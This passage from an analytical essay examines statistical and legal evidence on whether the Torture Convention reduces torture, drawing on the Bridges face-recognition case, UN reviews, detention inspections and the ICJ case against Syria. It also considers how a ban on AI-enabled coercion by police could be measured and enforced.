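Only five of the 35 tests showed a significant improvement, by a lenient standard that accepts a 10 per cent risk of a false alarm. If the tests were independent and the treaties did nothing, about two would show an improvement by chance. But the tests share much of the same data, so one chance pattern could easily show up in several of them.

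The Torture Convention accounts for two of the five, and both used Fariss's scores. No method showed that the convention significantly improved the CIRI torture score. All the favourable evidence on the convention therefore comes from Fariss's scores, whose trend Cingranelli and Filippov could reproduce without any data on torture.

### Random ratification dates

Chilton and Posner ran a placebo test on the five positive results to see how much of the apparent effect would have appeared without ratification. They gave every country a false ratification date, drawn at random from the years after the treaty opened, but kept the number of countries joining in each year the same as in reality. For example, Armenia joined the convention on discrimination against women in 1993 and Albania in 1994, but one draw might have put Armenia in 1987 and Albania in 2000.

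They repeated this 1,000 times for each result. A false date cannot have changed how anyone behaved, so any link between the false dates and human rights is due to chance. If the link with the real dates is no stronger than most of the links with false dates, it may be due to chance too.

Four of the five results failed the test, including both for the Torture Convention. In those four, the real link was not among the most extreme 10 per cent of the links that random dates produced. The fifth, a link between women's political rights and the convention on discrimination against women, was among the most extreme 10 per cent but not the most extreme 5 per cent.

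False positives are common in this data because a country's record changes slowly. A country that scored 0 for torture last year will probably score 0 this year, so twenty years of its scores contain much less information than scores from twenty unrelated countries. Standard formulas can fail to account for this and make an estimate look more certain than it is. Chilton and Posner describe how Stephen Chaudoin and two colleagues added World Trade Organization (WTO) membership to a series of published statistical studies. Membership was statistically significant far more often than chance would predict, for outcomes it had no obvious way of affecting.

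Chilton and Posner do not claim to have refuted any particular study. They used few control variables and did not test whether treaties work under special conditions, such as strong courts. They also accept that other models might give different results.

A failed placebo test doesn't prove that a treaty had no effect, because a three-level scale can hide a real improvement. The tests would also miss any effect the Torture Convention had on members and non-members alike. If its adoption in 1984 made torture more shameful everywhere, police may have changed their behavior in countries that had not yet joined, and comparisons based on the date of ratification would not detect that change.

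Chilton and Posner also doubt the treaty's effect because they think constitutions should influence governments more than treaties do, and earlier work by Chilton and Mila Versteeg found no link between constitutional bans on torture and how much torture occurred. But unlike the treaty, a constitution can't lead to a former dictator's arrest in London, so this finding is only indirect evidence about the treaty.

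### Newer statistical methods

Fixed effects can also distort the result when countries join a treaty in different years. The calculation can use early joiners as the comparison group for later ones, which is a problem if the treaty's effect grows over time. Newer methods compare joiners only with countries that have not joined yet.

*Effects of student human rights ordinances on mental health* (2025) applied such a method to South Korean ordinances on pupils' rights, which took effect at different times. It found no evidence that they improved pupils' mental health. It also found that, for nearly every outcome, the places it compared were following different trends before the ordinances began, so even the finding of no effect is uncertain. The study concerns schools rather than police stations, and it doesn't change the balance of evidence on the Torture Convention.

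A similar study of the Torture Convention would have too few non-members to compare with members, because so many countries have joined. Most of the useful comparisons would come from the convention's first two decades, when many states had not yet joined. For much of that time the annual reports were far shorter than they later became, and better statistical methods can't recover information that nobody recorded.

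### Pooling 224 studies

Mathieu Poirier and Steven Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, reach a harsher verdict with much more material. Asked whether treaties work in Nautilus' interview *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier answered, "Not really." Their verdict comes from a ten-year review, published in 2022 and led by Hoffman, an international lawyer at York University in Canada. As Hoffman recounts in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, the team went through 24,096 records, found 224 studies that had measured the effects of a treaty, and pooled the results of 82 higher-quality studies.

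The review covered six policy areas. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while treaties on human rights, the environment, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. The convention on children's rights had the most harmful results of any treaty reviewed, including an association with more child labour.

Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion were the only design choice that seemed able to help. Provisions for complaints, oversight or transparency made no measurable difference.

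The way the team combined these results makes them look less decisive. One study might measure torture, another child labour and another trade. These have no common unit, so the team converted every result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which is a measure of its uncertainty. A Z-statistic shows how clearly a study distinguishes an effect from zero, but not how large the effect is.

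Suppose one study finds that a treaty cut torture by 30 per cent, with a standard error of 20 points, and another finds that a treaty raised trade by 2 per cent, with a standard error of half a point. The Z-statistics are 1.5 and 4, so by that measure the trade treaty looks more than twice as effective, although the torture treaty may have done far more good.

The effects of trade treaties are easier to detect than those of human rights treaties. Customs officials record trade in detail, and a study of 100 countries can use up to 4,950 pairs of trading partners a year. A study of torture in the same countries has at most 100 scores a year, on a scale with only a few levels. Trade treaties probably do work better, because states can retaliate against those that break them, but some of the gap in the review may come from better data.

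Averaging studies also does not remove an error that many of them share. Long trends make treaties look better than they are, while stricter reports and the early ratification of some abusive dictatorships make them look worse. If these errors roughly cancel out, the pooled result could be close to the truth, but nobody has shown that they do. Poirier and Hoffman also list the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the WTO, among the treaties with the largest intended effects because it was associated with less child labour. The findings of Chaudoin and his colleagues about WTO membership give some reason to doubt that result.

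The headline, which says that most treaties "do not work", also goes further than the evidence. Poirier and Hoffman concede in their text that many of the treaties either have not worked or have had too little rigorous study to show that they did. The headline treats these very different failings as one. The team's plan for the review, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, was more cautious. It proposed separate analyses by policy area, outcome measured, number of countries involved and quality of method. Comparing torture treaties only with each other, on the same measure, would reveal more about torture, though less about treaties in general.

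The finding on enforcement is useful but tentative. The Torture Convention provides no way to fine or expel a member, so the evidence must come from other treaties, and governments may accept sanctions mostly in treaties they already intend to follow. The finding also depends on what counts as enforcement. The plan for the review listed "naming and shaming" alongside fines and legal penalties, which would mean the Torture Convention already has some enforcement. It has none if enforcement is limited to the examples in the published summary.

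Studies that measured from the date of signing found larger effects than those that measured from ratification, and studies that measured from a treaty's entry into force found none. Hoffman concludes that treaties work more by changing what governments regard as normal than by binding them legally. If he is right, researchers who start counting at ratification may miss part of a treaty's effect. But governments may also sign treaties when they are already improving, which would produce the same pattern even if the treaties had no effect.

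### Coercion that enters no annual report

Researchers who tried to measure the effect of a ban on AI-enabled coercion would face all these problems with much poorer data. Before a case can change a country's torture score, the victim has to recognise it and tell someone, a monitoring group has to believe the account and publish it, and a coder has to classify it as torture. A man with a broken rib can show an X-ray, but the man in front of the stress monitor has no injury and has never seen the screen. He might tell Amnesty that the officers kept waking him and always seemed to know what frightened him. Amnesty might then report the lost sleep without learning about the software.

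Other victims would not fit the categories. CIRI's scores for physical abuse cover torture, political imprisonment, killings and disappearances, and a family whose bank cards stop working has suffered none of these. The lawyer whom a security service is blackmailing may not complain, because that would draw attention to the photographs. The young man detained because of his risk score might count as a political prisoner, unless the police record him as an ordinary suspect.

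A country could therefore appear to reform while coercing just as many people. Suppose its police beat 1,000 detainees a year, and monitors learn of half of them. The police then switch to stress sensors and sleep deprivation for 800 detainees and keep beating the other 200. If monitors still learn of half the beatings but only 5 per cent of the new cases, they will report 140 victims instead of 500, a fall of 72 per cent, even though the police still coerce 1,000 people.

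Fariss's scores would not correct this, because they use killings as their fixed reference point. A government that stopped shooting its opponents and began tracking and blackmailing them instead would score much better.

The opposite error could occur later. Amnesty took years to start documenting disappearances in Guatemala, and human rights groups may likewise take years to learn how to recognise coercion by software. If they learned to do so around the time a ban took effect, reports would jump, and the ban would seem to have increased coercion.

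To avoid this, researchers would need records they could go back and count by a single standard, as historians do with past massacres. Interrogation software might supply them. A system that tracks a detainee's stress can also store when each session began, how long it lasted and how often the officers woke him. But the police would control those logs, and a force that had used the software to coerce detainees would have a strong reason to delete them.

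## When do courts, legislatures and protest make a treaty bind?

The Torture Convention could restrain the police in some countries even if its average effect is near zero. Researchers who look for those countries often start with the courts, because a national judge, unlike a UN committee, can throw out a confession or send an officer to prison.

For a court to make a treaty bind, five things have to go right. The treaty needs force in national law, a victim has to find a lawyer, evidence has to reach the judge, the judge has to rule for the victim, and the government has to obey. If each step succeeds 70% of the time, given that the earlier ones did, about one victim in six succeeds at all five (0.7⁵ = 0.17). Making one step certain would raise that only to about one in four, and no victim would succeed if any step always failed.

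### From the treaty to a judgment

In some countries, judges can apply a treaty as soon as the state has ratified it. In others, such as the United Kingdom, parliament has to pass a statute first. A government there can ratify the Torture Convention, never put it into national law, and leave its judges with little to apply. Emilia Powell and Jeffrey Staton point out in *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violation* that even a state with highly effective courts could escape its obligations this way.

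A victim who could sue may also decide not to. In Powell and Staton's model, he goes to court only if

q > cost of suing ÷ value of what a successful claim would restore

Here q is the chance that the courts are effective, meaning that judges will penalise the state and can enforce the penalty. Suppose a man would lose 10 by suing, counting legal fees and the risk of another visit from the police. If winning would restore 50, he sues when q is above 20 per cent. But no court can undo torture, and if winning would restore only 15, he needs a q above 67 per cent. A campaign group can lower the q he needs by paying his lawyer, and it may think the publicity worthwhile even if he loses.

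The police control most of the evidence about what happens in a police station. They write the custody record, they are often the only witnesses, and bruises may fade before a doctor sees them. Governments can also openly keep evidence out of court. In 2007, US judges refused to hear a lawsuit by Khaled el-Masri, a German citizen who said the CIA had imprisoned and abused him, because the case would have exposed state secrets. In 1999, Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the security service had no authority to shake suspects or tie them in painful positions. That court was in a better position because the government had largely admitted using these methods and argued that they were justified.

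A judge who has the evidence may still side with the police, out of conviction or because judges in that country usually defer to the government on security. If a judge does rule against the government, the government may ignore the ruling. Judges who expect defiance tend to avoid the cases that would provoke it, so a government may have a record of always obeying its courts even where they are weak.

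### Effective courts and torture

Powell and Staton, like Hathaway, expect a state that wants to torture to join the Torture Convention if its courts are weak, and to stay out or limit its obligations with reservations if its courts are effective. Effective courts should therefore make states less likely to both ratify without reservations and torture. They might also make states more likely to torture without having fully ratified.

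They tested both predictions on data from 1987 to 2000. Nobody can directly measure how far judges constrain a government, so they used five indirect measures. One was the share of a country's money held in forms other than cash, mainly bank deposits, on the theory that people trust banks more where courts enforce contracts. Another was a set of expert ratings of law and order, and the other three were ratings by different teams, all based on the US State Department's reports. The table gives the estimated probability of each outcome with weak courts and with effective ones. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

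| Measure of the courts | Ratified fully and tortured | Tortured without full ratification |
|---|---|---|
| Money held in banks | 88% → 76%* | 7% → 16%* |
| Expert ratings of law and order | 88% → 72%* | 11% → 14% |
| State Department reports, first team | 66% → 60%* | 31% → 34% |
| State Department reports, second team | 62% → 62% | 33% → 31% |
| State Department reports, third team | 53% → 57% | 42% → 32% |

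These figures count a state as torturing if monitors reported even one case that year. When Powell and Staton counted only states with at least 50 reported cases, the drop in the first column was larger on some measures. On the banking measure, for example, the figure fell from 63 to 44 per cent.

There is fairly strong evidence that effective courts are associated with less torture. The association held in nine of ten sets of estimates, all of which controlled for democracy, population and armed conflict. Only the banking measure supports the claim that effective courts deter states from ratifying, so the evidence for that claim is weak. Powell and Staton say that we should be far less certain about theories, including their own, that predict this deterrent effect.

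Even the stronger result concerns courts rather than the treaty, because the estimates for torture do not account for whether a state had ratified. Effective courts might reduce torture just as much by enforcing the constitution or ordinary criminal law.

Simmons came closer to isolating the treaty's effect. To correct for selection, she used factors that affect ratification but should not directly affect torture, such as how hard a country's constitution makes it to ratify a treaty. A president who needs a large majority in parliament will ratify less often, for reasons unrelated to the police. With this method, the Torture Convention improved conduct only in countries between stable democracy and stable autocracy, as she had expected. The method fails if those factors also affect torture other than through ratification, which is possible because a constitution that makes treaties hard to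 ratify may also constrain the police.

### What a victim can prove

Yonatan Lupu's *Best Evidence* (2013) offers the most useful explanation of why courts enforce some rights better than others. Lupu examined the rights in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights separately and found that joining the Covenant improved respect for freedom of speech, association, assembly and religion, but had no such effect on torture or other physical abuse.

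He explains the difference by what a victim can prove in court. An editor whose newspaper the government has closed can show the judge the closure order, and the organiser of a banned march can show the police's letter of refusal. But a man beaten in a cell has to prove that it happened, that an official did it, and sometimes which official, and the standard of proof is high if he wants that official convicted. Without enough evidence, even an honest, independent judge who is willing to apply the treaty may have to acquit.

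Another possible explanation is that governments want torture more than they want censorship, in which case better evidence would help less than Lupu expects. Monitors may also look harder at a country once it has ratified. They would then find more hidden beatings but few additional newspaper closures, which were already widely known, so torture would seem not to have declined even if it had. Lupu's other study of the same year found no effect for the Covenant, which is another reason for caution.

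Still, his explanation fits how courts work and does not depend on governments caring about their reputation abroad. It also suggests that judges could enforce a ban on AI-enabled coercion much better in some cases than in others. A British case about face recognition shows how much a well-supported claimant can prove about a police AI system.

### Bridges v South Wales Police

Between May 2017 and April 2019, South Wales Police used live face recognition at about 50 public events. Software compared each face the cameras picked up with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people. According to the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020), the system may have scanned around 500,000 faces, nearly all belonging to people who were not on a watchlist.

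Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, had been near the cameras twice, and he sued with the support of the campaign group Liberty. He had no record of being scanned, because he was not on a watchlist and the software would have deleted his image almost at once. But the police had used the cameras openly and did not dispute that they had recorded him. If they had used the cameras secretly, he would probably have had no case.

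British judges could already apply the European Convention on Human Rights because parliament had passed the Human Rights Act in 1998. Bridges relied on Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private life, and on British data protection and equality law.

He lost on every point in 2019 but won on three of his five grounds of appeal in 2020. The judges held that the rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. They also found that the police had not properly assessed the risks to people's data. They rejected his argument that the scanning was disproportionate, because they thought its potential benefits were great and its impact on him minor.

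Bridges's remaining success concerned racial and sexual bias. A police officer had reviewed 290 alerts, found that 208 were false, 98.5 per cent of them for white people, and concluded that he had seen no bias. The Court of Appeal explained in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020) that he could not have known whether the system was biased, because it had deleted the faces that caused no alert.

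About 205 of the false alerts were for white people and 3 were for everyone else. If the cameras had scanned 100,000 people and 1,000 of them were not white, the software would have wrongly flagged 3 in every 1,000 non-white people, compared with about 2 in every 1,000 white people. If 10,000 were not white, it would have wrongly flagged only 0.3 in every 1,000 of them. The same alerts could therefore mean that the software treated minorities worse than white people or much better. Deleting the faces protected people's privacy but also destroyed the evidence needed to tell which.

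The other way to look for bias was to examine the photographs the company had used to train the software. The company called the details commercially sensitive and would not release them. An expert witness for Bridges, the computer scientist Anil Jain, therefore could not say whether this system was biased, only that such systems sometimes are.

Bridges won on this ground without proving any bias. British law requires public bodies to consider how their policies might affect people of different races and sexes, and the judges held that this includes taking reasonable steps to find out. The police had never checked the software for bias or asked anyone independent to check it. They also couldn't rely on the officers who reviewed each alert, because people make mistakes identifying faces too. The judges wrote that the software company's wish for secrecy might be understandable, but that it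 didn't release the police from their duty.

A duty to check software for discrimination avoids the problem Lupu describes, because a claimant could win by proving only that the police had not checked. A claimant who had to prove the discrimination itself would have lost. Article 11 of the Torture Convention, which requires states to review interrogation methods, could support a similar claim over a stress monitor.

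Both sides agreed that a declaration that the police had acted unlawfully was a sufficient remedy, so the court awarded no damages and did not order the police to stop. The police did not appeal. Their deputy chief constable, quoted by Professional Security, said that nothing in the judgment "fundamentally undermines the use of facial recognition to protect the public".

### The 2026 ruling

More than five years passed before the English courts again considered the use of AI in public decisions, according to Panopticon's *AI and Policing*. In February 2024, London's Metropolitan Police stopped Shaun Thompson near London Bridge after software matched his face to a photograph of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's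 policy.

In April 2026, the High Court dismissed the claim. According to its *Press Summary* (2026), the court found that the policy, adopted in September 2024, did not have the defects identified in *Bridges*. The policy limited face recognition to three kinds of operation, listed who could go on a watchlist, and required senior officers to authorise each use. For operations in crime hotspots, one of the three kinds, the police divide London into hexagons and select those in the top quarter for crime within each command area.

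The claimants again had trouble with evidence, though of a different kind. The judges excluded or gave no weight to large parts of Carlo's statements because she had acted as an advocate rather than a witness. They also refused to admit expert reports on the cameras' reach and effectiveness because they thought the reports were irrelevant to whether the policy was lawful.

The claim was also narrow. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, notes that the judges did not consider whether the scanning was necessary, because the claimants had not asked them to. They also treated the policy's use for permanent cameras as speculation. They accepted that the police might have used the same watchlist at two locations, which could suggest that officers were not tailoring the lists as they should. But the claimants had challenged only the policy's contents, not how officers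 applied it.

Two months later, Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) reported plans to use the cameras in Soho and the West End. Euronews' *London police to scale up use of drones and live facial recognition* (2026) also reported the expansion. Thompson wants to appeal, and LBC reports that Big Brother Watch is crowdfunding a challenge.

So far, British judges have required the police to write clearer rules for face recognition and to check it for bias, but have not made them use it less, largely because no law bans the practice. The judges could decide only whether the police had regulated it properly and whether its benefits outweighed its harms. If a treaty banned stress monitors in interrogation and parliament made the ban national law, a judge would only have to establish that the police had used one.

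### Which coercion a judge could see

Lupu's distinction separates the forms of AI-enabled coercion roughly by whether the victim can see what the state is doing.

The families whose bank cards stop working would find it easiest to prove their case. They can show the refused payment and the missed clinic appointment, and when a rule affects thousands of people, banks and railway companies have instructions for applying it. Such treatment is similar to the restrictions on religion and speech that the Covenant seems to have reduced. But a government that punishes a religious minority through its members' bank accounts is unlikely to tolerate a judge who stops it, so these cases would probably fail at a later step.

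Face recognition at a protest is easy to prove if the police announce it, as they did in Cardiff. If they hide it, a protester they visit a week later may never learn how they found her. Judges can sometimes infer that police used it, as the European Court of Human Rights did in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023).

The young man detained on a risk score is somewhere in between. Nobody disputes that he is detained, and in many countries the police have to justify it. But their reason depends on software that the vendor may refuse to explain. A judge who followed the reasoning in *Bridges* would not accept the vendor's secrecy as an excuse, and might release him if the police could not explain the score. A more deferential judge would treat the score as expert evidence.

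The lawyer whom a security service is blackmailing has the threat on her phone but cannot show who sent it, so the blackmail is about as hard to prove as a beating in a cell.

The stress monitor may be even harder to challenge in court, because a detainee who does not know the software exists cannot tell his lawyer what to ask for. If he does find out, and a judge orders the police to hand over the logs in time, he could have better evidence than most torture victims, though the judge would need an expert to interpret it.

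### Legislatures and protest

Legislators may still be able to restrain a government when judges cannot get evidence. In *Legislative Veto Players and the Effects of International Human Rights Agreements* (2015), Lupu found that human rights treaties reduced repression more in countries where the executive needed the consent of more groups in the legislature. An opposition party that can block a police budget can act on enough suspicion of torture, while a judge needs proof beyond reasonable doubt that officers tortured a particular man. A treaty also gives the party a respectable reason to refuse the funding.

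Legislators could matter for AI-enabled coercion because they can act before anyone is hurt. They could refuse to pay for stress monitors, or demand to know what the police have bought. They have less influence where the police can buy software from a general budget, or where the governing party has a majority and supports the purchase.

Protest is a less reliable restraint. Courtenay Conrad and Emily Hencken Ritter argue in *Treaties, Tenure, and Torture* (2013) that a human rights treaty has two opposing effects on a leader. It makes lawsuits more likely, which discourages torture. But it also encourages people to protest, because they expect the government to hold back, and a leader who fears losing power may respond with more repression.

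In the earlier example of the decision rule, the benefit B was 10 and a treaty raised the expected penalty from 5 to 15. A secure leader can ignore the new protests, so B stays at 10, below the penalty, and the coercion stops. For an insecure leader, crushing the protests may be the only way to stay in office. If that raises B to 20, the coercion continues because B still exceeds the penalty.

Their statistical results fit this account. After adjusting for which governments choose to join, they found that the Torture Convention reduced torture under leaders who were secure in office and made no clear difference under leaders who were not. Their book, *Contentious Compliance* (2019), develops the argument by treating repression and dissent as two sides of one conflict, and concludes that treaties can improve human rights by changing the course of that conflict. A rise in protest after ratification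 may therefore be partly an effect of the treaty, so a researcher who controls for protest may remove part of the treaty's effect.

The finding about secure leaders is hard to reconcile with Simmons's, because leaders of countries in transition often have a weak hold on power. Both could be right if the treaty works mainly under the more secure leaders of these countries, but neither study establishes that.

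### The danger of looking for exceptions

Researchers have reported that treaties work better, or only work, in democracies, in countries moving towards democracy, or in countries where citizens belong to many international organisations, leaders are secure, or legislatures can block the executive. Some of these conditions probably matter, but a researcher who divides countries in enough ways will find a group in which even a useless treaty seems to work.

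If a treaty has no effect and a researcher tests it in ten unrelated groups, with a 5 per cent risk of a false positive each time, the chance of at least one false positive is 40 per cent. With twenty groups, it is 64 per cent. Real groups overlap, which changes these figures, but researchers can also choose among several measures of torture, periods and control variables. Journals may then be more willing to publish the one positive result than the nineteen null results.

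Powell and Staton tested their claim that effective courts make states more likely to torture without fully ratifying, using five measures of courts and two definitions of torture. They published all ten results, and one, which used the banking measure, was significant. Had they reported only that result, effective courts would have seemed to deter ratification.

The finding that effective courts restrain torture is more believable than most of the others because it held across nearly all of the measures used and has an obvious explanation. Other researchers need to test the claims about secure leaders and legislatures with new data. Researchers who plan to study a ban on AI-enabled coercion could avoid much of this problem by publishing, before the ban takes effect, which countries they expect it to change and how they will measure the result.

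## Do reporting, inspection and international courts reduce torture, and could they examine AI systems?

A detainee who cannot prove his case to a national judge may still get some help from abroad. Experts in Geneva can question his government, inspectors can visit the police station, and another state can sue his own. None of them can release him or jail the officers, so their influence depends mostly on what they can find out.

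### Reports to the Committee against Torture

The Committee against Torture consists of ten independent experts elected by the Torture Convention's members. Each state must send the committee a report within a year of joining and another at least every four years. The report covers matters such as criminal law, police training, prison conditions and the outcome of torture complaints. Campaign groups can send their own accounts, known as shadow reports. The experts question the state's delegation, then publish their concerns and recommendations, but they cannot enforce the recommendations.

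Many states report late or not at all. Creamer and Simmons (2019), in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, found that 25 of the 162 members of the Convention against Torture had not sent a first report by the end of 2017, and another 37 had a later report overdue. Autocracies are about as likely to report as democracies, but they admit less in their reports.

Even so, Creamer and Simmons found that repeated reviews were associated with better conduct among 154 member states between 1988 and 2014. Each additional review was associated with a Fariss score 0.235 points higher two years later. For comparison, Argentina's score rose by 0.267 in the year a new president purged the leadership of the army and police. A single review had an estimated effect of 0.15, barely distinguishable from zero.

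States that go through reviews differ from those that avoid them, so Creamer and Simmons weighted the data to make the two groups comparable. Suppose 80 of 100 states with a national human rights institution undergo a review, but only 20 of 100 states without one do. Each reviewed state with an institution then counts as 1.25 states (1 ÷ 0.8), and each without one counts as 5 (1 ÷ 0.2). The reviewed group now counts as 100 states with an institution and 100 without, and similar weights give the unreviewed group the same balance. The real calculation used more than a dozen characteristics, including each country's earlier score.

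Weighting, like matching, cannot correct for unmeasured differences between states, so Creamer and Simmons calculated how large such a difference would have to be to undermine their result. If reviewed states would have scored 0.1 points better even without review, the effect would no longer be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. That is a small difference, given that Ukraine's score rose by 0.185 in the year after its Orange Revolution.

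Long trends are another problem. A country's reviews accumulate over time, so a long trend in its scores could be mistaken for an effect of the reviews. The calculation adjusts for a trend common to all countries, but not for trends specific to individual countries. Since the upward trend in Fariss's scores comes from the records of killings, the result is encouraging evidence about repression in general, but weaker evidence about what happens during interrogations.

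Creamer and Simmons think reviews work by giving people something they can use to put pressure on their own government. Between 2007 and 2014, the committee received more than five shadow reports for each state report, and in most years domestic groups sent more of them than international ones did. When Ecuador reported in 2009, a local foundation for victims of violence described ill-treatment in detention that did not match the government's account, and the committee took up the discrepancy. But local groups were much more reluctant to write about governments that tortured systematically, possibly because it was less safe to do so.

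Newspapers in 15 Latin American countries also wrote more about the convention in years when the committee reviewed their governments. In 2009 the committee recommended that Chile match its legal definition of torture to the convention's. A bill the president proposed that year failed, but legislators who cited the recommendation introduced another in 2014. It passed in 2016 without an article that would have ruled out amnesties for torture and time limits on prosecuting it. Creamer and Simmons chose Latin America because its press and campaign groups were relatively free, so these cases show how a review can work where conditions are favourable.

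### Reforms timed for a review

Governments also review each other. In the UN Human Rights Council's Universal Periodic Review, diplomats from other governments question each UN member about its human rights record every four or five years. The session lasts three and a half hours.

The council held a lottery in 2007 to decide the order of countries' reviews. In *International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability*, Schmidt (2025) used this lottery to avoid the selection problem that affects most research on treaties. Because the lottery set the year of each country's review, the timing could not depend on whether the government was already reforming or its police had just killed a protester. For the years 2008 to 2020, Schmidt compared countries under review with those that were not.

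The chance that a government granted an amnesty to political opponents was 2.4 per cent in a year without a review and 4.4 per cent in a review year. The chance that a government began prosecuting its own officials for abuses rose from 13.5 to 18.2 per cent. But governments created only one truth commission across all review years, whereas the usual rate would have produced about seven. Truth commissions investigate past abuses and may uncover previously unknown ones.

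Schmidt argues that governments under review adopt measures that make them look good and avoid those that might expose them. At Israel's delayed review in October 2013, its delegation announced that the government was releasing a group of Palestinian prisoners that night. Such a release benefits the prisoners whatever the motive, but Schmidt found that reviews had no effect on torture or political killings in the review year or the next three years.

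The findings on trials and truth commissions are less secure than the one on amnesties. The lottery did not choose the review year for 56 states, whose dates depended on their terms on the council. When Schmidt simulated other lotteries with those 56 dates fixed, only the result on amnesties held up well. Dietrich, Hug and Pauselli (2025), in *Conflict-related sexual violence and the Universal Periodic Review*, also found little consistent effect on sexual violence by armed forces after other governments had raised it. They note that the United States has said it will not take part in the new round of reviews.

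Creamer and Simmons also found very little effect from a single review, so Schmidt's results do not refute them. The lottery cannot test their claim about repeated reviews because it changed when each state was reviewed, not how many times. The two bodies also differ, since diplomats have allies to protect and the committee's experts are supposed to be independent. Still, Schmidt's method is better for establishing cause and effect, and Schmidt detected changes in what governments announced but none in how their police behaved.

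A government questioned about AI-enabled coercion could respond in the same way. It might publish rules on interrogation software and prosecute one officer for misusing it, while avoiding any inquiry that would examine the software's logs.

### Visits to places of detention

Inspectors can compare what a government reports to the UN with what they find in the cells. Under the Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture, which has more than 90 members, an international subcommittee of 25 experts visits a few countries each year, and each member must set up its own inspection body, called a national preventive mechanism.

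Both may visit any place where the state holds people or might hold them. They can choose which detainees to interview, talk to them without guards present, and see all information about how officials treat them. A state can object to a particular visit by the subcommittee only temporarily and for urgent reasons, such as serious disorder in the prison. In return, the subcommittee keeps its findings confidential unless the state agrees to publish them or refuses to cooperate. Governments do not always allow the required access. The subcommittee suspended a visit to Australia in 2022 because two Australian states, New South Wales and Queensland, would not give it full access.

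Inspectors will rarely be present when torture happens. If police hold a man for two days, and inspectors spend one unannounced day at the station every two years, the chance that they come while he is there is about one in 365. Otherwise, they will learn what happened to him only if he talks to them later, perhaps in prison, or if the records show something was wrong. A lawyer who comes to the station on the night of his arrest has a much better chance of preventing the abuse.

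The best evidence on prevention, *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016), supports this. Richard Carver and Lisa Handley worked with local researchers to study 16 countries, including Chile, India, Norway and Turkey, over the three decades from 1984. They scored how common, severe and widespread torture was each year. They also scored more than 60 preventive measures, separating what the law required from what officials did.

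Safeguards in the first hours and days of detention had the strongest link with lower torture. These include telling the family, letting the detainee see a lawyer and an independent doctor, bringing the detainee promptly before a judge, and never holding anyone in an unofficial place. Police had to follow these rules in practice, since a right to a lawyer did little if the lawyer couldn't reach the detainee. Prosecuting torturers had the second-strongest link. Monitoring by visiting bodies ranked third, with a smaller but measurable effect, and bodies that only handled complaints had no measurable effect.

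This ranking is more believable because the Association for the Prevention of Torture, which commissioned the research, had campaigned for the Optional Protocol and would presumably have liked inspection to come first. But the research covered only 16 countries, and reforms tend to happen together. A new government might admit lawyers to police stations in the same month that it orders the police to stop beating people, and it is hard to separate the effects of the two changes statistically. The Optional Protocol entered into force only in 2006, so most of the evidence on monitoring is about other kinds of visit.

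Inspectors may also help to bring about the safeguards that rank above inspection, because they can check whether the police actually call the lawyer. A visit can also prompt a legislature to act. According to Creamer and Simmons, the Committee against Torture told Argentina in 2004 to create a national inspection body, and little happened for eight years. The subcommittee visited in 2012, and a law followed within months. One senator urged his colleagues to hurry because the visitors would be back.

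### One state suing another

Article 30 of the Torture Convention allows one member state to sue another at the International Court of Justice. The two states must first try to negotiate. If that fails, either can request arbitration, and if they cannot agree on how to organise it within six months, either can go to the court. A state can opt out of this procedure when it joins, as China and the United States did.

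A state can sue without having been harmed itself. The court decided this in 2012, after Belgium sued Senegal over Hissène Habré, a former dictator of Chad who was living in Dakar. The judges ordered Senegal to prosecute him unless it extradited him. A special court in Senegal convicted him of torture and other crimes in 2016, about 25 years after he fell from power.

Canada and the Netherlands are now using Article 30 against Syria, which joined the convention in 2004. Syria had refused to allow inquiries by the Committee against Torture but had not opted out of the World Court's jurisdiction. The Netherlands announced its intention to act in September 2020, Canada joined it in March 2021, and they filed the case in June 2023 after attempts at negotiation and arbitration failed.

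A final judgment can take many years, so they also asked for eight emergency measures. In November 2023, the court granted two, with two judges dissenting. Syria had to preserve evidence and take all measures within its power to prevent torture. Yasmin Mashaan, a co-founder of an association of victims' families, told Syria Direct that it was good to have these measures, but "we expected more than this."

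Nothing suggests that the case made President Bashar al-Assad's prisons safer before rebels overthrew his government in December 2024. Syrian victims' groups do credit it with a 2022 law against torture. According to Syrians for Truth and Justice's *Position Paper Issued by a Number of Syrian Civil Society Organizations* (2026), pressure from the proceedings pushed the government to pass the law, though it was not put into practice. The timing fits, but these groups support the case and so have a reason to credit it with results.

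The case continues because the court's orders bind Syria whoever governs it. After Assad fell, Canada and the Netherlands asked for more time, partly because new evidence was emerging. The International Court of Justice's procedural order *Application of the Convention against Torture* (2024) gave them until 3 June 2025 to submit their full argument, a deadline they met, and gave Syria until 5 October 2026 to answer. Hearings normally follow the written stage, so a judgment is probably not coming soon.

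Syria's new government welcomed the case in June 2025. But Syrians for Truth and Justice and the other groups report that torture persists in some detention centres, and that evidence from the Assad years has been destroyed or neglected. The groups want the government to join the Optional Protocol and let inspectors in. A case between states cannot convict individuals. A court in Damascus convicted Assad in his absence while he was in Moscow, but *A Sentence in Damascus and An Accused in Moscow* (Abdulghany and Roth, 2026) describes glaring problems with the trial.

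The Syrian case suggests that the World Court is too slow to protect people now in detention, and that it may be more useful to a new government that wants to break with the past. States also seldom sue each other over torture, for the same reasons they are reluctant to impose sanctions over it. The court's order to preserve evidence would carry over best to AI-enabled coercion, because police can erase a year of interrogation logs in a few seconds. A state that did so after such an order would have broken a binding obligation, even if nobody learned what the logs contained.

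### Finding the software

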